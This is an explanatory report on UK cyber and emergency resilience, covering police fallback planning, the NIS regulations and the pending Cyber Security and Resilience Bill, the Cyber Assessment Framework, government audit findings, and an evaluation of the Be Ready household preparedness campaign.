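Police forces can limit what an attack on a supplier exposes by sharing less data with suppliers. In 2023 a ransomware attack on Digital ID, a company that makes identity cards, exposed details of Metropolitan Police officers and staff, and thieves took the names and photographs of thousands of Greater Manchester officers. A card maker needs photographs to print cards but may not need to keep them afterwards, so forces can require deletion within a fixed period and ask for proof.

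Records on informants, victims and safeguarding need tighter access controls than ordinary files, with a second proof of identity at login. The force should close accounts the day people leave. It can check this each month by comparing the payroll with the list of active users.

Evidence needs protection against tampering as well as theft. For each file, software can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If the force stores the fingerprints on a separate system, it can later show that a restored video matches the original. This works only if staff record the fingerprint when the file first arrives.

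The legal database breach adds a risk of impersonation during an outage. Officers who can't use a database will phone colleagues for information, and an impostor with a stolen directory could do the same. Staff should ring the caller back on a number from the force's own printed list before reading out anything sensitive.

### Rehearsing

Inspectors found that preparation for attacks, including backups and incident response, was underdeveloped, and recommended exercises in both. Police Digital Services' *NCSP Cyber Incident Management* (2025) set a minimum national standard for forces. It was due for review in October 2026, so planners should check that they have the current version.

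The police chiefs admitted that resilience has a low profile and competes with daily pressures, so a full exercise every month is unrealistic. A force could run a one-hour paper drill for each control room team every quarter, a full-shift exercise every year, and a timed restoration of one important system from backup. Some drills should take place at night, and a chief officer should take part in the full-shift exercise. Several police and fire leaders told inspectors that cyber security wasn't part of daily operational decisions, but they would have to make the hardest decisions if these systems were lost.

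### A control room without its dispatch system for 72 hours

Imagine a force that logs 900 incidents a day, with 60 in the busiest hour. An average incident stays open for three hours. The number open at once is roughly:

open incidents = new incidents per hour × average hours open

At the busiest time, the force receives 60 new incidents an hour and each stays open for an average of three hours, so 180 are open at once. If one dispatcher can safely follow 12 incidents on paper, the force needs 15 dispatchers. With only ten on duty, it can handle 120 open incidents, so it has to take on only 40 new incidents an hour and postpone reports such as lost property and old thefts.

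The first task is to find the officers. If 80 patrols each take 30 seconds to report their location and current job, a roll call takes 40 minutes on one radio channel or 20 minutes on two. Patrols already at violent incidents should report first.

During the first day, dispatchers can't see the history of an address, so they send officers in pairs to more calls. If all 80 patrols were single officers, pairing them all would leave 40 patrols. With fewer patrols, incidents take longer to clear. If the average rises from three hours to four and 40 new incidents come in each hour, 160 will be open at once, and the ten dispatchers will be overloaded again.

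By the second day, the main dangers are tired staff and shift changes. With 12-hour shifts, there are five handovers in the 72 hours, and a card can go missing at any of them. Custody staff also face a legal deadline, because police in England and Wales can normally hold a suspect for only 24 hours without charge. Without a recorded arrest time, they could detain someone unlawfully or release someone dangerous.

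The control room manager should check for signs of failure every hour:

| Sign that the fallback is failing | Response |
|---|---|
| An emergency card has waited longer than the force's limit without a patrol | Stop taking non-urgent reports and bring in more dispatchers |
| The cards on the desks don't match the numbers issued | Pause routine work and find the missing cards |
| A patrol misses a roll call and nobody knows its last location | Treat it as an officer in danger |
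| 999 calls wait longer in each successive shift | Send calls to another force, if one still has a working control room |
| Staff share incident details through personal phones | Find out what the official method lacks and fix it |

Averages can hide the first of these problems. A control room could answer most calls quickly while one card lay under a keyboard for two hours, so the manager needs to check the emergency that has been waiting longest.

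After the dispatch system returns, staff still have to type in the paper cards. Three days at the normal rate produce 2,700 cards, which take 270 hours to enter at six minutes each, or about four days for ten clerks working seven hours a day. Until they finish, a search of the system will miss recent incidents, so dispatchers should keep the cards within reach and check them before sending officers to an address.

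## How to check that operators and public bodies have acted

An entry in the National Risk Register doesn't oblige anyone to act. The duties to prepare come from cyber security regulations made in 2018, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and, if it passes, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Each leaves out some of the organisations that the register's scenarios would affect.

### Cyber security law

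The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 apply to large operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some online services, such as cloud computing. Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report, within 72 hours, any incident that significantly disrupts their service. The maximum fine is £17 million. The regulations normally cover a drinking water supplier if it serves at least 200,000 people. They don't cover sewage services, although the register's water scenario includes the loss of both drinking water and sewage services.

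The Bill would extend these rules, but it was not yet law on 5 December 2026. It passed its final Commons stage on 16 June and had its first full debate in the Lords on 14 July, the day the risk register was published, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Martin reported that peers defeated the government twice in October to demand regular reviews of the legislation and a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. MPs considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and peers were due to examine the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

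Royal Assent won't bring all the new duties into force. Many of the reforms need further regulations (Travers Smith, *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*) and are expected to start in phases (ADS, *Updating the UK’s cyber security regulations*). A company that says in early 2027 that it complies with the new Act may be referring to duties that don't yet apply to it. It is more useful to ask which duties have started and what the company has done about the rest.

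The Bill would cover data centres above a size threshold, companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, and medium and large managed service providers, which run IT for other organisations. The minister who opened the Lords debate said that these providers have deep access to their customers' systems, according to the text reproduced by Westminster Brief. Regulators could also designate individual suppliers as critical. The Bill would cover some of the companies that run police computers, though not the police forces themselves.

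Operators would have to send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. They would also have to report some serious breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. Current rules do not require this, which is why the water companies' five reports of cyber attacks were voluntary. Reported incidents will probably rise once the new rule takes effect, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

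To check whether a company met a deadline, an inspector needs to know when staff first became aware of the incident. If a control room logged an intrusion at 10 pm on Friday, the first notice would be due by 10 pm on Saturday and the full report by 10 pm on Monday. If the company counted from a management meeting on Monday instead, its first notice would appear to be on time but would be more than a day late.

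Data centres, managed service providers and some online services would also have to notify customers who had probably been harmed by an incident. Genuine warnings can look like fraud, since both may ask people to change their passwords. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of 1,000 UK adults had doubted whether a message was genuine. The survey came from a company that sells email software, but the company's advice to agree in advance how to verify warnings is sound.

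As introduced, the Bill would raise the maximum fine for serious breaches to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and set a limit of £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. The maximum for a serious breach would be £80 million for a company with a turnover of £2 billion, and £17 million for any company with a turnover below £425 million. Fines work less well on public bodies, because a fine on an NHS trust comes out of the budget that pays for repairs. Peers have also discussed making executives personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

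The government added to its plans for the Bill while the Bill was in the Lords. *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August it proposed further measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky suppliers. On 19 October it tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and consultation with industry would follow, so operators have nothing to comply with yet. If the government uses the power to collect consistent reports, those reports could provide some of the missing evidence on how much AI contributes to real attacks.

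### Emergency planning law

The Civil Contingencies Act divides local responders into two groups. Category 1 includes the police, fire and ambulance services, councils and many NHS bodies. They must assess risks, write emergency plans, keep their own services running as far as they reasonably can, and warn the public. Category 2 includes water, power and telephone companies, which mainly have to cooperate and share information.

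The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is hard to enforce. If a body fails in its duties, a minister or another responder can take it to the High Court, but the Act sets no fines for such failures and has no inspectorate of its own. Local Resilience Forums aren't legal bodies, so the duties belong to their members, and a forum can have a weak plan without any one member clearly being at fault.

| Organisation | 2018 regulations | Bill | 2004 Act |
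|---|---|---|---|
| Large water company | Yes, for drinking water | Yes, with wider reporting | Category 2 |
| NHS hospital trust | Yes | Yes, with wider reporting | Category 1 |
| Police force or council | No | No | Category 1 |
| Commercial data centre | Not for renting out space | Yes, above the size threshold | No |
| Managed service provider | Not for managing IT | Yes, if medium or large | No |
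| Central government department | Generally no | Generally no | Mostly no |
| Carmaker or supermarket | No | No | No |

The police row of the table matters most for the new register entries. Police forces must plan to keep working through an emergency, but no cyber regulator can fine them for neglecting computer security. MPs have also disputed the omission in the last row, asking why the Bill leaves out the food sector. A minister had to write to them to explain, and UK Parliament's list of papers includes the letter.

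Other laws fill some of the gaps. Data protection law requires almost every organisation to keep personal information secure, and water companies have separate emergency duties under the Security and Emergency Measures Direction. Neither requires a supermarket to show that it could keep selling food after an attack. The Lords committee on resilience proposed legally requiring companies and public services to run regular stress tests, which would cover many of the organisations the Bill leaves out.

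### How the Cyber Assessment Framework works

The 2018 regulations don't define "appropriate and proportionate" measures in detail. Regulators often use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework to judge whether an operator has taken them. The framework has four objectives:

- managing security risk, including knowing what needs protection and which suppliers it depends on
- protecting against attack, through measures such as access controls, secure networks and backups
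- detecting attacks, by monitoring systems and looking for intruders
- limiting the harm, through response, recovery and learning from incidents

Version 4.0, published in August 2025, divides these objectives into 14 principles and 41 outcomes. Assessors grade each outcome "achieved", "not achieved" or, for many outcomes, "partially achieved". The NCSC lists signs of good and bad practice for each grade. An organisation should normally show all the good signs to be graded "achieved", and one bad sign is usually enough for "not achieved". Assessors can depart from the list if the organisation has another sound way of reaching the outcome.

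The regulator decides which grade an operator needs on each outcome, and the full set of required grades is called a profile. "Partially achieved" may be enough for one outcome but not for another. The percentage of outcomes achieved doesn't measure how secure a company is, because one that has achieved 35 of the 41 could still lack the control that would have stopped an attacker.

Operators usually assess themselves first. The Drinking Water Inspectorate checks water companies in England and Wales, and other regulators check their own sectors. Central government departments assess their critical systems under a scheme called GovAssure, and independent reviewers test the answers. Councils can use a version of the NCSC's framework, but no regulator enforces it. The NCSC writes the framework but doesn't inspect organisations against it.

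Full results usually stay confidential, because a list of failed outcomes would help attackers. A councillor or journalist can still ask for details that would help attackers little: the date of the last independent assessment, the profile the assessors used, the number of outcomes that fell short and how many of those had also fallen short the time before. The last is the most revealing, because an organisation that finds the same faults every year is not fixing them.

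### One outcome worked through

One of the outcomes on protection concerns backups. It asks whether the organisation holds secure, usable and current copies of everything it needs to restore an essential service. For a water company, that includes the programs and settings of its control equipment as well as its office files. An assessor might weigh the evidence like this:

| Question | Evidence that would help the company pass | Evidence that would not |
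|---|---|---|
| Do the backups cover everything? | A list of all control devices, each matched to a dated copy | A policy stating that the company backs up all critical systems |
| Could an attacker destroy them? | A test in which an administrator's account fails to delete the protected copies | A diagram showing a second server on the same network |
| Do they work? | A signed record of a timed restoration, including the faults found and fixed | A software report that last night's copy finished |
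| Does the process depend on one person? | Automatic copying, and a restoration by staff who didn't design the system | Instructions that only the senior engineer has used |

Suppose the company has secure backups of everything and tests them regularly, but an engineer has to start some backups by hand. "Partially achieved" would be a reasonable grade, because the engineer might forget or be on holiday. If the backups leave out the controllers at one important treatment works, the grade should be "not achieved", however good the rest are, because the company couldn't restore the service.

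Evidence that wouldn't pass still has some value. A policy shows what managers intended, and a software report shows that a backup copy exists, but the company could have both and still fail to restore a pumping station.

Assessors also have to decide how many sites to test. Suppose a company has 200 sites and the backups at 10% of them don't work. If an assessor picks ten sites at random, the chance that all ten backups restore correctly is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Testing 29 would cut the chance of missing the problem to below 5%. The calculation doesn't hold if the company chooses the sites, because managers will offer sites they trust.

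### What auditors and officials have found

According to POST, 28% of the public sector's IT in 2024 was "risky legacy", meaning outdated, hard to update and at high risk from attack. The government's State of digital government review gave the same percentage for central government alone, so the share in councils and police forces may be quite different. The figure also doesn't separate more urgent systems, such as an old emergency dispatch system, from less urgent ones, such as an old payroll system.

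In January 2025, the National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, reported that independent reviewers had found significant gaps in the cyber resilience of 58 critical government systems. It also reported that departments were using at least 228 legacy systems, and that the government didn't know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. The findings on the 58 systems are stronger evidence than the 28% figure, which counts old technology, because the reviewers tested specific controls.

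The government published its Government Cyber Action Plan on 6 January 2026, the day MPs first debated the Bill in full (TLT, *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, 2026). The plan came with more than £210 million and set up a Government Cyber Unit to lead the work across departments. In it, the government conceded that it would miss its earlier target of making all public bodies resilient to known weaknesses by 2030. The plan's first phase runs to April 2027.

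The unit now exists, and in April its deputy director for cyber services, Michael Brunton-Spall, told the Lords committee that government and the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". The plan was only three months old, too new to judge, so his assessment is best used as a baseline. If the next independent reviews find the same weaknesses in the same systems, the plan will have done little for them, however much of the money departments have spent.

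POST also reports that, according to the National Audit Office, old systems survive for reasons including high costs, skills gaps, cultural barriers and divided responsibility. Money alone won't solve divided responsibility. If one department owns a system, another depends on it and a supplier runs it, each can wait for the others to pay for its replacement.

### Separating completed work from plans

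The government published its first annual progress report on the Resilience Action Plan alongside the register. The report, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), lists many achievements, but several are publications, pilots or promises. The security minister's foreword overstates two of them. It lists "publishing a Transport Resilience Strategy" as action taken, but the body of the report says the strategy is due later in 2026. It also says the government has introduced five local Chief Resilience Officers, but recruitment for the fifth post was still under way.

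| Work | Position in July 2026 | Evidence that it had improved preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Local assessments covering cyber attacks and loss of water | Carried out, with no results in the report | Forums show which gaps they have closed |
| Internal review of 23 national response capabilities | Carried out, with challenge from a dedicated team | A repeat review finds fewer weaknesses |
| Energy Sector Cyber Security Strategy | Published in June, with a four-year timetable | Energy operators meet the milestones |
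| Cyber Resilience Index for critical infrastructure | Pilot planned for 2026 | The government repeats the measurement and publishes sector totals |
| Peer reviews of Local Resilience Forums | Pilots held in spring, full launch due by autumn | Forums act on the reviewers' findings |
| New expectations for lead departments | Due in autumn | Someone outside the department checks whether it meets them |

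The local assessments are the most relevant to the new entries because they examined how ready forums were for a cyber attack and a loss of water. The Cabinet Office wrote that the assessments had helped departments find gaps between local and national plans. Without the results, a reader can't tell how ready most forums were. A council's scrutiny committee could ask its own forum for a summary and a list of the actions that followed.

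The progress report also includes a promise of a National Cyber Action Plan, meant to protect the wider economy. This is separate from January's Government Cyber Action Plan, which covers the public sector's own systems. Martin reported that the national plan had faced delays and that his sources expected it in mid-November.

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wrote that the government "appears complacent" and that many resilience plans and committees don't connect with one another. Its proposals include a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and regular publication of the UK's performance against seven preparedness commitments made to NATO in 2016. Regular publication would help outsiders most, because the government would have to report against a list set in advance. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the findings and was already working with local,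 regional and national bodies.

### Three commitments to check in 2027

The review of the Civil Contingencies Act is due to report in March 2027. The government has asked the public for views and says it is looking for "targeted changes", so a complete rewrite is unlikely. The report won't change anyone's duties by itself. But ministers can add organisations to the Act's lists by order, with Parliament's approval, so they could give data centre operators duties without a new Act. How the review treats data centres will be a good sign of whether officials have connected the review to the new register entries.

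A second commitment is to give mayors and strategic authorities, the regional bodies that many mayors lead, a formal role in emergencies. The Cabinet Office says they can provide visible leadership and question whether local services are ready, and the review will consider making them legal responders. A mayor could press a water company and a police force to compare their plans. But an extra leader could slow decisions, and mayoral areas don't always match the police areas on which forums are based. A check on this commitment should cover whether mayors and strategic authorities have defined powers, staff and money, because attending meetings alone would change little.

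The Lords committee proposed regional coordination centres and legal status for the forums (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). Its inquiry also found that central government was holding back councils' efforts to prepare (Ford, *Lords inquiry finds councils left out of emergency planning*, 2026). Giving mayors a role wouldn't fix that if departments still kept councils out of national planning.

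The third is Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, a national home defence exercise planned for 2027. The progress report describes the exercise without using that name. It should involve hundreds of officials and everyone from local responders to ministers. The government is also updating its "War Books", the plans for how departments would respond to conflict and threats against the UK mainland.

It will be easy to verify that the exercise took place, but its value for the new entries depends on its design. A useful exercise would simulate losing water, police systems and data centres at the same time and include the private companies that run them, to show whether their plans rely on the same tankers or technicians.

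The public may have to wait to learn what government exercises found. Exercise PEGASUS, the government's largest pandemic exercise, informed a strategy published in March 2026, but the government doesn't aim to publish its full report until the winter. On a similar timetable, the report on a home defence exercise held in late 2027 might not appear until 2028 or 2029. Some findings will have to stay secret, but the government could still publish the number of recommendations, the departments responsible and their deadlines.

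### Who pays

The NCSC has complained about "tech on the cheap", and the public sector's record supports the complaint. According to POST, the State of digital government review found that funding decisions usually favoured programmes with short-term, predictable returns, often to the detriment of resilience and security. Replacing an old system before it fails brings no visible benefit, so a manager with a tight budget has good reason to leave the job to a successor.

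Operators can reasonably reply that they don't fully control their budgets. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, sets what companies can charge over five years, and the current period runs to March 2030. A security duty that starts in 2027 may therefore come after a company has agreed its spending. The company would then have to cut other work, ask shareholders for money or seek permission to recover more from customers. Budget limits are still a weak excuse for leaving a controller open to the internet, because disconnecting it costs little.

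According to ADS, the Bill would let regulators recover the full cost of inspection from the organisations they oversee and require them to show how they used the money. This would protect inspection from public spending cuts but give regulators less reason to keep costs down. Twelve regulators would share the job, so a company that operates in several sectors could pay for overlapping checks. The Lords committee was more worried that regulators would have too little capacity to enforce the rules.

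Police forces and councils can't raise prices, and they compete with other local services for public money. The five areas with new resilience officers share £3.5 million in 2026/27, an average of £700,000 each. At that rate, extending the programme to all 38 English forums would cost about £26.6 million a year. The committee wants secure funding for every forum, but the government has not promised it.

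Peers argue that preparation is cheaper than recovery, and cite an annual cost of cyber attacks close to the £15 billion that Eagle gave them. That total covers the whole economy, including many losses that better planning by forums or water companies wouldn't prevent, so it can't establish whether a particular project is worth funding. To judge that, an operator needs to estimate how much sooner the project would restore its service and what each day of disruption costs.

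The strongest argument for public involvement is that taxpayers may bear the risk anyway. After the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the government guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan to help protect the company's suppliers. A guarantee costs nothing if the borrower repays, but the public took on the risk for a company that no cyber regulator had required to prepare for an attack. If ministers expect to step in again, they have good reason to require companies to take basic precautions first, and to make those outside the Bill pay for their own.

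## Preparing a household, and judging the Be Ready campaign

The government also wants households to do some of the preparing and pay for it themselves. On 14 July 2026 it announced a public campaign to help people prepare for emergencies, including cyber attacks. Louise Sandher-Jones, the armed forces minister, later told MPs that the campaign would come with more information about threats from hostile states (Langford, 2026, *UK to launch national resilience campaign this year*).

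Be Ready began on 22 October with a checklist and a renamed website, as the first stage of a three-year campaign. The launch statement, the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), gives last winter's storms and the summer's wildfires as examples and does not mention cyber attacks. The campaign's home page, *Are you emergency ready*, mentions cyber attacks alongside severe weather in its first sentence. The home page of the government's earlier site, *Prepare*, listed flooding, fires and power cuts instead. The Cabinet Office says much of the advice has not changed.

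The choice of examples could affect what people do. Forecasters can often predict a storm days ahead, so a family thinking only of bad weather may put off buying water until there is a warning, but an attack on a water company will probably come without one.

### The checklist, item by item

The full checklist is on the campaign page *Be ready for emergencies*. The table below matches each item to the service it stands in for and shows how many people had it before the campaign began. The percentages come from the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026*, which questioned 10,791 adults from online panels between 27 February and 11 May.

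| Item | Lost service it covers | Who had it in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottled water for three days | Mains water for drinking | 4% |
| Food that keeps and needs no cooking, for three days | Shops, fridges and cookers | 60% |
| Hand sanitiser, wet wipes and bathroom products | Running water for washing | 71% had sanitiser, 68% had wipes |
| Torch and spare batteries | Electric light | 53% had a torch |
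| Blankets, sleeping bags and warm clothing | Heating | – |
| Battery or wind-up FM radio | Internet, television and mobile networks | 23% |
| Charged power bank | Mains power for phones and some medical devices | 54% |
| Cash and cards | Card payments or cash machines | 60% had at least £10 in cash per person |
| Paper copies of documents and phone numbers | Online records and phone contacts | 29% had numbers or information on paper |
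| First aid items | Prompt medical help | 63% |
| Essential medicine | Pharmacies and prescription systems | 76% of those who need it had a week's supply |
| Ready-to-feed formula, nappies and wipes | Safe water, a way to boil it, and shops | 57% of 112 parents who needed formula had a week's supply |
| Pet food and bottled water | Shops and mains water | – |

Most households already have much of the list, and the items most often missing are water and radios. These make sense as first purchases for someone who has time to buy only one or two things.

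The radio matters because it may be the only way to get official advice. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Public health advice from UK CMOs during a national power outage* (2025) contains scripts for the UK's four chief medical officers, ready for broadcast if power fails nationwide. Broadcasting could fail too, and the register's scenario for a digital resilience failure includes its loss. The campaign website won't carry live information during an emergency, so households should print the checklist and write down the frequencies of their usual stations now.

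Cash is the checklist item most specific to a digital failure. An attack on a data centre could stop card payments while the lights and taps still work. The checklist suggests a mix of notes and coins but doesn't give an amount, because needs differ. A family could add up what it spends on food, fares and medicine in three days and keep that much in cash.

The campaign advises buying food the household would normally eat. Cyber attacks can disrupt shops as well as home kitchens. Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) reports that in October an attack on French supermarket chains made refrigerators heat up in hundreds of stores, which had to throw food away. The checklist recommends tins but leaves out a tin opener, which is worth adding.

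No item makes up for the loss of police systems. The closest is the advice to swap contact details with neighbours and discuss how to help each other during an outage.

### Water for four people for three days

The checklist recommends 3 litres of drinking water per person per day. For a family of four, that makes:

4 people × 3 litres × 3 days = 36 litres

The family needs more for cooking and washing, but the current checklist gives no figure. The government's 2024 advice recommended 10 litres per person per day as a more comfortable supply that allowed for basic cooking and hygiene. On that basis:

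4 people × 10 litres × 3 days = 120 litres

The smaller amount is 18 two-litre bottles and the larger is 60, which would weigh 120 kilograms. If a bottle costs 50p, the family would spend £9 or £30. The printable *Be Ready Checklist* (2026) suggests adding an item or two on ordinary shopping trips. At two bottles a week, the family would have its drinking water in nine weeks and the larger amount in thirty.

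The other 84 litres don't all have to be bottled, since tap water in clean containers will do for washing. A quarter of people have a water butt, and rainwater can flush a toilet, unless the water company has asked people not to flush because its sewage pumps have stopped. The checklist recommends looking at expiry dates every six months.

People overestimate how much bottled water they have. When the Cabinet Office asked whether they had enough for three days, 37% said yes, although the question specified at least 9 litres per person. When it asked how many litres they had and divided the answer by household size, only 4% had enough and 82% had less than one day's supply. The Cabinet Office advises using the second set of figures. Those figures leave out other drinks, so some of the 82% would still have enough to drink on the first day.

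### The Priority Services Register

The Priority Services Register is a free list of customers who need extra help when their electricity, gas or water fails. Households can check whether they qualify and sign up through one website, which passes their details to the utility companies. Many households qualify, including those with children under five. The register covers Great Britain, while Northern Ireland has similar lists called Customer Care Registers.

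For someone who can't carry water home from a collection point, signing up may be more useful than anything on the checklist. It tells the company who needs help, but doesn't guarantee that help will arrive. The water company in the earlier example had to supply 500,000 people, or about 208,000 households. If a tenth of those households were on the register and a van could make 60 deliveries a day, the company would need nearly 350 vans to reach each one daily. People on the register should still keep some water if they can.

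Unlike a burst main, a cyber attack may also leave staff unable to open the list when they most need it, if ransomware locks the company's customer records. Companies should keep a recent copy offline, and anyone checking a company's plans can ask to see that copy used in an exercise.

### Why three days, when recovery could take months

The campaign's reasoning is that households with three days of supplies can cope while help goes first to those who need it most. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said at the launch that prepared households would reduce pressure on the emergency services. Preparing therefore partly benefits other people, and that benefit grows as more households take part.

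In the half-million example, if the survey's percentages held, only about 8,300 of the 208,000 households would have three days of drinking water, and about 171,000 would have less than a day's. If the campaign raised the share with three days' supply from 4% to 25%, almost 44,000 more households could stay away from the collection points at first. That is roughly the number that 12 of the 58 points could serve in a day, at 3,600 households each. The actual reduction in demand would be smaller, because these households would still want water for washing.

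In the register's water scenario, recovery could take several months, far longer than three days of supplies would last. A family of four would need 1,080 litres of drinking water for 90 days, and few homes could store that much. Household supplies are a way to get by until a water company sets up tankers and collection points.

Stored food will not keep a dialysis machine running or restore lost bank records. People whose health depends on power or water also need a plan with their hospital or care provider. Households should replace the supplies they use as soon as they can buy more, because a company that restores its systems in a hurry could lose them again.

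### A "lacklustre" launch

The campaign met criticism within a day. PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over "Lacklustre" National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reported complaints about how the government had introduced it. Will Driscoll of the Institute for Government, a think tank, was more sympathetic but worried that people wouldn't notice it. In *Action stations* (2026), he recalled that many people had rolled their eyes when the government sent a phone alert about wildfires in August. He also admitted that after Russia put its nuclear forces on alert in 2022, he bought batteries and candles but lost interest before buying food or water.

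The Cabinet Office had said at the launch that the campaign would build gradually. More than 500 charities, businesses and other organisations had agreed to share its material, and radio and social media advertising aimed at older people and families with young children would follow. That answer is reasonable for October, but it won't be if few people have heard of the campaign by next spring.

There is also a case for starting the campaign quietly. Carey (2026), in *Beans, water and radios sell out after UK's stockpile warning*, reported a rush on supplies only five days after the launch. A louder start might have emptied more shelves, leaving less for the people least able to shop early.

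### Reluctance to talk about war

Driscoll also argued that Britain is too shy about mentioning war, and that friends elsewhere in Europe were much less complacent about it. A month later, the PoliticsHome opinion article *The public want the full truth about the threats they face* (2026) warned that half-truths could do more harm than good. Sandher-Jones promised more information about hostile states, which gives this complaint some force because the launch statement contained none.

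The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) objected for a different reason. Its *'Be Ready' won't keep us safe. We need to 'Protest and Survive'* (2026) compared the advice to Protect and Survive, the government's civil defence campaign of the 1980s. Officials had tried to avoid that comparison. In August, according to Midlane's *Brits Told to Stockpile Water and Tinned Food* (2026), one of them told the Financial Times that the campaign would be nothing like "duck and cover", the American cold war advice.

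Ministers' remarks have been more direct than the Cabinet Office's written material. Wes Streeting, the defence minister, asked whether households and businesses were ready for hostile states or terrorists to disrupt essential supplies, and how people would cope if the payment systems at their local supermarket failed. Gulf Times reported that he told the BBC the government wanted people to be "alert but not alarmed".

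The government's survey gives some support to both sides. In early 2026, 28% of people thought war was likely to affect their area within two years, up from 19% a year earlier, and 42% thought the same of a cyber attack on critical infrastructure. Leaving these threats out of a launch statement won't stop people worrying about them. But 19% said they avoided preparing because they found emergencies stressful to think about, and a campaign that dwelt on war might put them off. Since the same supplies are useful in a storm or an attack, the campaign could explain hostile threats plainly on its website and continue to feature the weather in its advertisements.

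### Households that can't afford to stockpile

The objection about cost is the hardest to answer. In *How can you buy food to prepare for a crisis*, McRae (2026) wrote that the people most at risk in an emergency are also the least able to prepare, and that many food banks were already struggling to provide food each week. Annie McCormack, who chairs the charity Broke not Broken, told her that people on the poverty line would again "feel the brunt" of something beyond their control.

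In the Cabinet Office survey, the most common barrier to preparing was lack of money, which 29% of respondents mentioned, up from 27% the year before. Another 25% didn't want to buy things that might go out of date, and 18% had no space to store supplies.

The government replies that many steps cost nothing, such as joining the Priority Services Register, and that it designed the rest to be cheap. It worked on the campaign with charities that support people who use food banks or have insecure housing. Jarvis said that "those who can follow this advice should follow this advice", which would leave more help for everyone else. The checklist also includes a suggestion to donate spare items to people who can't afford their own.

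This argument works only if responders know who has no supplies and can reach them. A family without savings may not qualify for the Priority Services Register, and a food bank may run short in the same emergency. The Cabinet Office says the government has set aside up to £2.5 million for civil society organisations in England between October 2026 and March 2029, but that is about £1 million a year for the whole country. Local Resilience Forums could do more by agreeing in advance which food banks and community centres will receive water and food on the first day.

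### Sweden, France, Ireland and the Netherlands

France, Ireland and the Netherlands also advise people to prepare for three days of disruption, which the Cabinet Office presents as support for the British figure. Their agreement shows that the advice is common, but not that three days is the right length, because governments learn from one another and the Cabinet Office says it drew on other countries' experience.

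Sweden is much more open about the reason for preparing. The guide it issued to the public in 2024 is titled *In case of crisis or war*. Driscoll wrote that people had read it and that stockpiling food was not uncommon there, but he was relying on conversations with friends. Sweden has also had conscription since 2017, so a British government that copied the guide wouldn't necessarily get the same response.

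Sweden has also advised people to hold about 1,000 krona (roughly $105) in cash in case national payment systems fail, according to Semafor's *UK government urges public to stockpile food* (2026). The British survey counted anyone with £10 per person, so its 60% figure would probably be much lower by the Swedish standard. Sweden also announced this year that it would build up public reserves of food and fuel, which would help households that can't stockpile their own.

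### Whether advice changes behaviour

In July the Cabinet Office wrote that households and businesses would need a "profound cultural and behavioural change", informed by robust evidence from social and behavioural science. The best British evidence so far is the Cabinet Office's own survey, which it ran with 10,536 adults in 2025 and again in 2026, both times before Be Ready began.

The proportion who remembered seeing advice about emergencies in the previous 12 months rose from 19% to 23%. But among those who remembered where they had seen it, the proportion who said they had acted on it fell from 63% to 56%. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how many adults had both seen advice and acted on it:

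2025: 0.19 × 0.63 ≈ 12%

2026: 0.23 × 0.56 ≈ 13%

More people had noticed the advice, but hardly any more had acted on it, perhaps because the people easiest to persuade had already heard it. A campaign that only reaches more people could therefore have little effect.

Only 14% of adults had visited the government's old Prepare website, but those who had were more active, and 74% of them said they had acted on its advice. People who look up emergency advice are probably already more willing to prepare, so this doesn't show that the website persuaded them.

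All of these answers share the weakness of being self-reported. "Acting" could mean buying a single torch, and the answers about bottled water show that people can overstate their preparations. Reports of empty shelves are evidence of real purchases, but a few shoppers buying for a month could empty a shelf as easily as many families buying for three days.

A fairer test would run extra advertising or leaflets in some areas but not in similar ones, then count supplies in both. Without such a comparison, a storm or a well-publicised cyber attack could raise the national figures and the campaign would get the credit. Northern Ireland, which planned its own Be Ready NI campaign for the summer of 2026, isn't a clean comparison because people there can also see the UK campaign.

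### Signs that Be Ready is working

If the 2027 survey runs in the same months as the last one, it will start about four months after the launch. These are the results to look for:

| Measure | Before the launch | What would suggest success |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of bottled water, counted in litres | 4% | A clear rise, including among poorer households |
| People who say they have three days of water | 37% | A smaller gap between this and the counted figure |
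| Adults who remember seeing advice | 23% | A rise among older people and families with young children |
| Adults who saw advice and acted on it | About 13% | A rise that keeps pace with the number who saw it |
| Battery or wind-up radio at home | 23% | A rise, since few people buy one for any other reason |
| Eligible households on the Priority Services Register | Utility companies hold the figures | More sign-ups, and accurate details when companies check them |

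The number of litres of water people store is the best single measure because they are unlikely to exaggerate it by accident and the starting figure is so low. With almost 10,800 people in the sample, the margin of error on a figure of 4% is about 0.4 percentage points, so a rise to 6% would be a real change. Local results are much less certain. The survey had about 8,000 respondents in England, including extra people recruited to cover every forum area, which gives an average of 211 for each of the 38 forums. With a sample of that size, the margin is about 2.6 points, so a forum that appeared to rise from 4% to 6% might not have improved.

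The Cabinet Office should also keep the wording of the survey question the same. It changed the wording in 2026, so nobody can tell whether households had more water that year than in 2025.

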